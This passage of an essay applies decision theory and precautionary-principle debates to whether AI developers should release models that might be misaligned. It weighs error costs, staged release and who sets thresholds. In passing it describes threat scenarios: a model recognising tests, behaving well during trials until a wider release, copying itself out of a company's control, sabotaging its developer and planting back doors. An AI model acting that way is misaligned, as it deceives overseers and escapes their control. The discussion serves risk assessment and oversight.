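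Page wanted regulators to minimise expected cost, which requires knowing the cost and probability of each mistake. The National Academies chapter *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* describes the rule of thumb he suggested because the probabilities are often hard to find. Under this rule, when the possible harm is many times greater than the benefit, regulators should act if there is "at least a reasonable doubt" about safety, instead of waiting until harm is more likely than not. Minimising expected cost leads to that 50% threshold only if the two mistakes are equally costly.

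Irreversible harm strengthens the case for guarding against false approvals. Kaivanto draws on work from the 1970s about whether to develop wilderness. Wilderness can be developed later but not restored once developed, so anyone who expects to learn more has a reason to wait. Approving a harmful technology likewise removes the option of deciding later with better evidence, and Kaivanto counts that option's value as part of the cost of a false approval. An AI release would be irreversible in this way if the model's weights were made public or the model copied itself to outside computers.

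Small risks also add up over many releases. If a developer ships 100 models, each with a 0.1% chance of being misaligned, there is about a 9.5% chance that at least one is. Society could absorb that risk if each false approval caused limited damage. The risk is much harder to accept if a single false approval could cause an irreversible catastrophe, which would also destroy the benefits of every later model.

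Some critics of rapid AI development describe the stakes in personal terms. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads separate 2026 papers by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as arguing for acceleration, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom, who is 58, writes that the race towards superintelligence affects his chances of living to 65.

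### The case against a fixed presumption

Page's examples included food colourings and the fluorocarbon propellants in spray cans, which people could easily give up or replace. According to *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, a general presumption of danger protects people only if one mistake does far more harm than the other, blocking a product does not sacrifice large opportunities, and blocking it does not create significant new risks. All three assumptions are open to dispute for advanced AI.

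In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes a strong case that blocking sacrifices a great deal. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, because everyone alive today will die without some large medical advance. Considering only the interests of existing people, he finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. In his simplest model, if superintelligence would raise life expectancy to 1,400 years, the acceptable risk for someone with 40 years left is as high as 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an average of 42.

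One critic replied that the same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom also leaves out future generations. The online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* acknowledges that a full answer would have to include other important factors.

The 97% figure comes from comparing developing superintelligence now with never developing it, but a release decision usually concerns a shorter delay. Suppose that people have a one-in-40 chance of dying each year, that blocking a model delays the benefits by one year, and that the developer fixes any misalignment in that time. A false block then loses each person an average of 35 years, which is 2.5% of 1,400. A false approval loses the other 1,365, since 97.5% of people would have lived through the delay and received the benefits. Under the cost rule, the developer should ship if *p*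 is below 2.5%, the chance of dying during the delay. This calculation is crude, but it keeps Bostrom's assumptions about the benefits and gives a far lower threshold.

Bostrom himself allows for such a delay. In his abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), he favours moving quickly to the capability in many cases and then pausing briefly before full deployment. The forum post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also concludes that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but calls any such estimate very speculative.

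Blocking a release can also create new risks. When governments phased out the CFCs that were damaging the ozone layer, manufacturers switched to substitutes, some of which were toxic in animal tests or contributed to global warming. Kaivanto uses this case to argue that regulators should count the harm an intervention causes when they evaluate it. If a careful developer withholds a benign model, its customers may turn to a less careful company, whose models might be worse and whose influence would grow, and this raises C_block. A false approval also does less extra harm if a rival would release an equally dangerous model anyway. But every developer in a race can make this argument, so it can lead all of them to release models that none would have released alone.

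Estimates of harm may also be too high. In *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks*, Viscusi, Huber and Bell found that households overvalued uncertain threats in their drinking water, including traces of prescription drugs and the weedkiller atrazine. They warn that policies based on such reactions may misdirect regulators' resources. Caution can also be counted twice, if an assessor reports the highest plausible value of *p* and a manager then applies a cost ratio that already includes a generous allowance for doubt. It is better to estimate *p* as accurately as possible and put the extra weight on harm into the cost ratio, where other people can see it and object.

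The asymmetry remains despite these objections, but they are reasons to estimate it separately for each release, because a model that slightly improves on one already in use has different benefits and a different worst case from a model that can run a research laboratory.

### Can assessors leave the costs to someone else?

The cost rule combines a factual estimate with a judgement about values. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether scientists can make the estimate without the judgement. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that they can't. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. People would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles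 has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be, before the first atomic test, that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists need neither accept nor reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let others act on it. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, and so still has to make a value judgement. That doesn't seem to follow, because the scientist can also be unsure about the 2%, and can report how much new evidence would be likely to change it.

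Later defenders of Rudner, especially the philosopher Heather Douglas, pointed to choices that scientists must make before they reach a final probability, such as which model to use and how to classify ambiguous data. In an alignment assessment, for example, graders must decide whether a strange transcript counts as misbehaviour, and a strict grader will produce a different value of *p* from a lenient one.

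MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, answers that analysts can run the calculation under several reasonable choices and report the range of results. MacGillivray also objects more broadly that both sides imagine regulators testing whether something is safe, when regulators mostly estimate the size of a risk and compare possible responses. The Delaney Clause, an American law, once treated any food additive that caused cancer in animals as unsafe. It became unworkable as chemists found more and more carcinogens in food, some far more potent than others. A similar rule for misalignment could also become unworkable, since better monitoring will probably find some unwanted behaviour in every model.

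MacGillivray also objects that a significance test formally measures only random error, whereas bias is often the larger problem in risk assessment. In release tests, likewise, a model that recognises the test weakens the evidence more than a small sample does. How much a mistake matters also depends on the action taken. Overestimating a flood risk wastes much more if the response is to move a town than if it is to improve evacuation plans. Similarly, the same *p* might justify blocking a public release but not a trial with a few customers.

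These are good reasons to report an estimate of *p* instead of only a pass or fail. A developer still needs error rates to work out how a clean audit changes *p*. But a low error rate doesn't replace the estimate, because *p* also depends on how common misaligned models were to begin with. Adelman also warns against treating a significance level as a standard of proof.

Part of Rudner's argument still applies to a developer. Its assessors can follow Jeffrey and report only probabilities, but the company then has to release the model or hold it back, and either choice implies a view about how bad each mistake would be. The assessors may have to make value judgements too. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that science advisers must do so for practical reasons, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. In August 2026,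 for example, Anthropic chose a risk rating of "low" although it thought the evidence could plausibly support "very low". Choosing between two ratings in a borderline case means deciding which mistake would be worse. If the company had given a range of probabilities, its readers could have made that judgement themselves.

### Precaution, innovation and waiting

Kaivanto's model brings the costs, the starting probability and the quality of the evidence together. It uses signal detection theory, a method for choosing a cut-off when two groups have overlapping scores. Suppose an audit gives each model a suspicion score. Benign models average 0 and misaligned ones average *d*, and both groups vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A larger *d* means better evidence. The cut-off that minimises expected cost is

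*d* ÷ 2 + ln(benign odds × C_block ÷ C_approve) ÷ *d*

and the developer blocks any model that scores above it. The table applies this formula when 10% of models are misaligned, so the benign odds are 9.

| Cost of a false approval relative to a false block | Benign models blocked, weak evidence (*d* = 1) | Misaligned models shipped, weak evidence | Benign models blocked, strong evidence (*d* = 3) | Misaligned models shipped, strong evidence |
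|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 35% | 27% | 7% | 6% |
| 100 times | 97% | 0.2% | 24% | 1% |
| 1,000 times | Over 99.99% | Under 0.001% | 53% | 0.1% |

With weak evidence and a ratio of 1,000 to 1, the developer would block almost every model whatever its score, so the audit would hardly affect the decision. Kaivanto calls this a red light and identifies it with a moderate version of the precautionary principle. If a false block is by far the worse mistake, the developer would ship almost every model. This is a green light and corresponds to a moderate innovation principle. The same rule can therefore lead to either principle, depending on which mistake is worse and by how much. Between these two extremes, the evidence still affects the decision, and Kaivanto recommends an amber light, meaning "wait and monitor".

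Weak evidence narrows the amber range. If the audit can't distinguish the two groups at all, even a slight difference in expected costs leads to shipping everything or blocking everything. Kaivanto suggests that this could explain some of the polarisation over AI. People who don't trust risk research treat it as uninformative, so they decide based only on their view of the costs. Better tests could bring these people closer together without changing their values, if they trust the tests.

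The amber light is partly an interpretation, because the basic model has a single decision date and its cut-off sorts every AI model into "ship" or "block". To justify waiting, a developer has to show that the extra evidence is worth the delay. Suppose a model has no flags in 300 episodes, so *p* is 0.7%, and that a false block costs 1 and a false approval costs 1,000. Shipping now has an expected cost of 7.3, and blocking permanently has an expected cost of 0.99. If the delay costs 0.05, running another 300 episodes and shipping only if they are also clean has an expected cost of 0.67. That total covers the delay, the risk of blocking a benign model that gets a flag, and the risk of shipping a misaligned one that doesn't. Provided that the model can't recognise the new episodes as tests, waiting is the best of the three options until the delay costs about 0.38.

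### When staged release lowers the cost of error

A developer can also gather evidence by releasing an AI system to a few users first. Kaivanto uses the decision model to explain regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator lets a company try a product for a limited time and on a small scale. There were 142 active sandboxes worldwide according to a 2024 count, many of them for financial technology. Britain's medicines regulator runs one for AI medical devices. Kaivanto argues that a sandbox limits how much harm a product can do, which keeps the cost ratio in the amber range while the regulator learns more.

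The small scale alone doesn't achieve this. A trial that reaches 1% of users may cause 1% of the harm but also bring only 1% of the benefit, so the ratio between them stays the same. The trial is worthwhile because it can reveal whether the full release would be safe, with a fraction of the harm that could result from testing the model on everyone.

For the model with a clean record in 300 episodes and a cost ratio of 1,000 to 1, a trial that wrongly stops 5% of benign models must catch at least 87% of misaligned ones before a clean trial would justify full release. These misaligned models have already passed the audit, so the trial has to expose behaviour that the audit could not. A trial that caught only half of them would leave *p* at about 0.4%, and the developer would still have to withhold the model.

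Staged release works best when harm grows with the number of users, appears early and can be undone. A model that occasionally gives bad medical advice fits these conditions fairly well, because a small group of patients and doctors might notice the problem before many people were hurt, and the developer could then withdraw the model. Evidence gathered after release is also best at revealing flaws that appear in ordinary use.

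Starting with a limited release works badly when a single failure could cause the full damage. If a model copies itself out of the company's control during a trial with 100 customers, the damage may be as great as with 100 million. Releasing the weights to a few outsiders has the same weakness, because any of them could pass the weights on. A strategic model could also behave well throughout the trial and wait for a wider release, when it has more to gain.

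Some of the most serious harms could happen before the trial begins. Developers usually use a new model themselves before customers do, and employees may give it access to code, research and the training of later models. These users are few, but they include the people whose work a misaligned model would be most likely to target. Internal use is therefore a poor first stage for testing whether a model would sabotage its developer. The decision to start using a model internally needs its own release test, with error rates that reflect the harm from wrongly approving the model and the loss from wrongly delaying it, which may be only a few weeks of faster research.

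Kaivanto also argues that sandboxes for general-purpose models would need a different justification. A regulator can list what might go wrong with a device that reads X-rays, but it can't list every use of a model that can write, program and operate other software. Without such a list, nobody can confidently estimate how serious a mistake would be. A developer can still learn from a limited release, but it shouldn't assume that a trial without incidents has tested the most harmful uses.

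### Who pays for each mistake and who sets the rates

The cost rule adds up the harm from each mistake without considering who suffers it. Adelman quotes an argument for precaution that too little regulation gets people injured or killed, while too much hurts the regulated industry, so it seems fairer for industry to bear the uncertainty. MacGillivray considers this incomplete, because unnecessary restrictions can also lower people's incomes and use up public money that could have done more good elsewhere. Wrongly blocking an AI system's release could deprive patients of a better treatment, and they would have had no say in the decision either.

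Developers and the public face different losses from the same mistakes, even when they agree about every fact. Suppose society loses 1,000 from a false approval and 1 from a false block. If the developer would bear 1% of the harm from a false approval and half the loss from a false block, its losses are 10 and 0.5. It would ship whenever *p* was below 4.8%, although the threshold for society is 0.1%. Legal liability would raise the developer's share of the harm, but no company could pay for a global catastrophe. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* raises the related worry that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be best for humanity. If so, spreading safety techniques might not always reduce overall risk, because such people could use safer methods to deploy systems they would otherwise have held back.

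The two kinds of mistake also create unequal political pressure. Writing about toxic chemicals in *Cranor's Reply*, Cranor (1994) says that some mistakes are inevitable, so the question is which ones to make. A company will obviously oppose a wrongful restriction on its product, but the victims of a wrongly allowed product are often scattered and may never discover that the same product harmed them. Similarly, a developer would know what it had lost if its model were blocked, while people harmed by a back door that a model had planted months earlier might never connect the damage to the model.

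Cranor adds that slow assessment does harm when dangerous products are already on sale. In AI, slow testing leaves misaligned models in use for longer if models ship unless someone objects, and it delays the benefits of benign models if they need approval first. A regulator that chose its error rates carefully could still do badly by taking too long to test.

Minimising expected cost may be unfair even if everyone agrees about the figures. Cranor objects that it can let small benefits to many people outweigh severe harm to a few. Page (1981), in *A Framework for Unreasonable Risk in the Toxic Substances Control Act*, bases his analysis on efficiency but accepts that a complete definition of unreasonable risk would also consider equity. A regulator could respond by giving more weight to harms to people who neither agreed to the risk nor stood to gain from it.

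The developer has the model and the test results, so it is well placed to estimate *p*, but it is a poor choice to set the cost ratio for everyone else. Outsiders would also need enough access to check its estimate. MacGillivray argues that analysts should estimate risks as neutrally as they can, and that society's values should be brought in openly when the decision is made. For AI, that would mean a public body setting the ratio, or at least a maximum acceptable *p*, after hearing from people who might be harmed and people who want the benefits. Interest groups would probably contest every figure, as Kaivanto expects.

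Developers already weigh a false approval against a false block whenever they ship a model, whether or not they write the ratio down. A company that released a model it thought had a 2% chance of being misaligned would be acting as if a false approval were at most 49 times as bad as a false block. If it published the 2% figure, the people a false approval would harm could decide whether they agreed.
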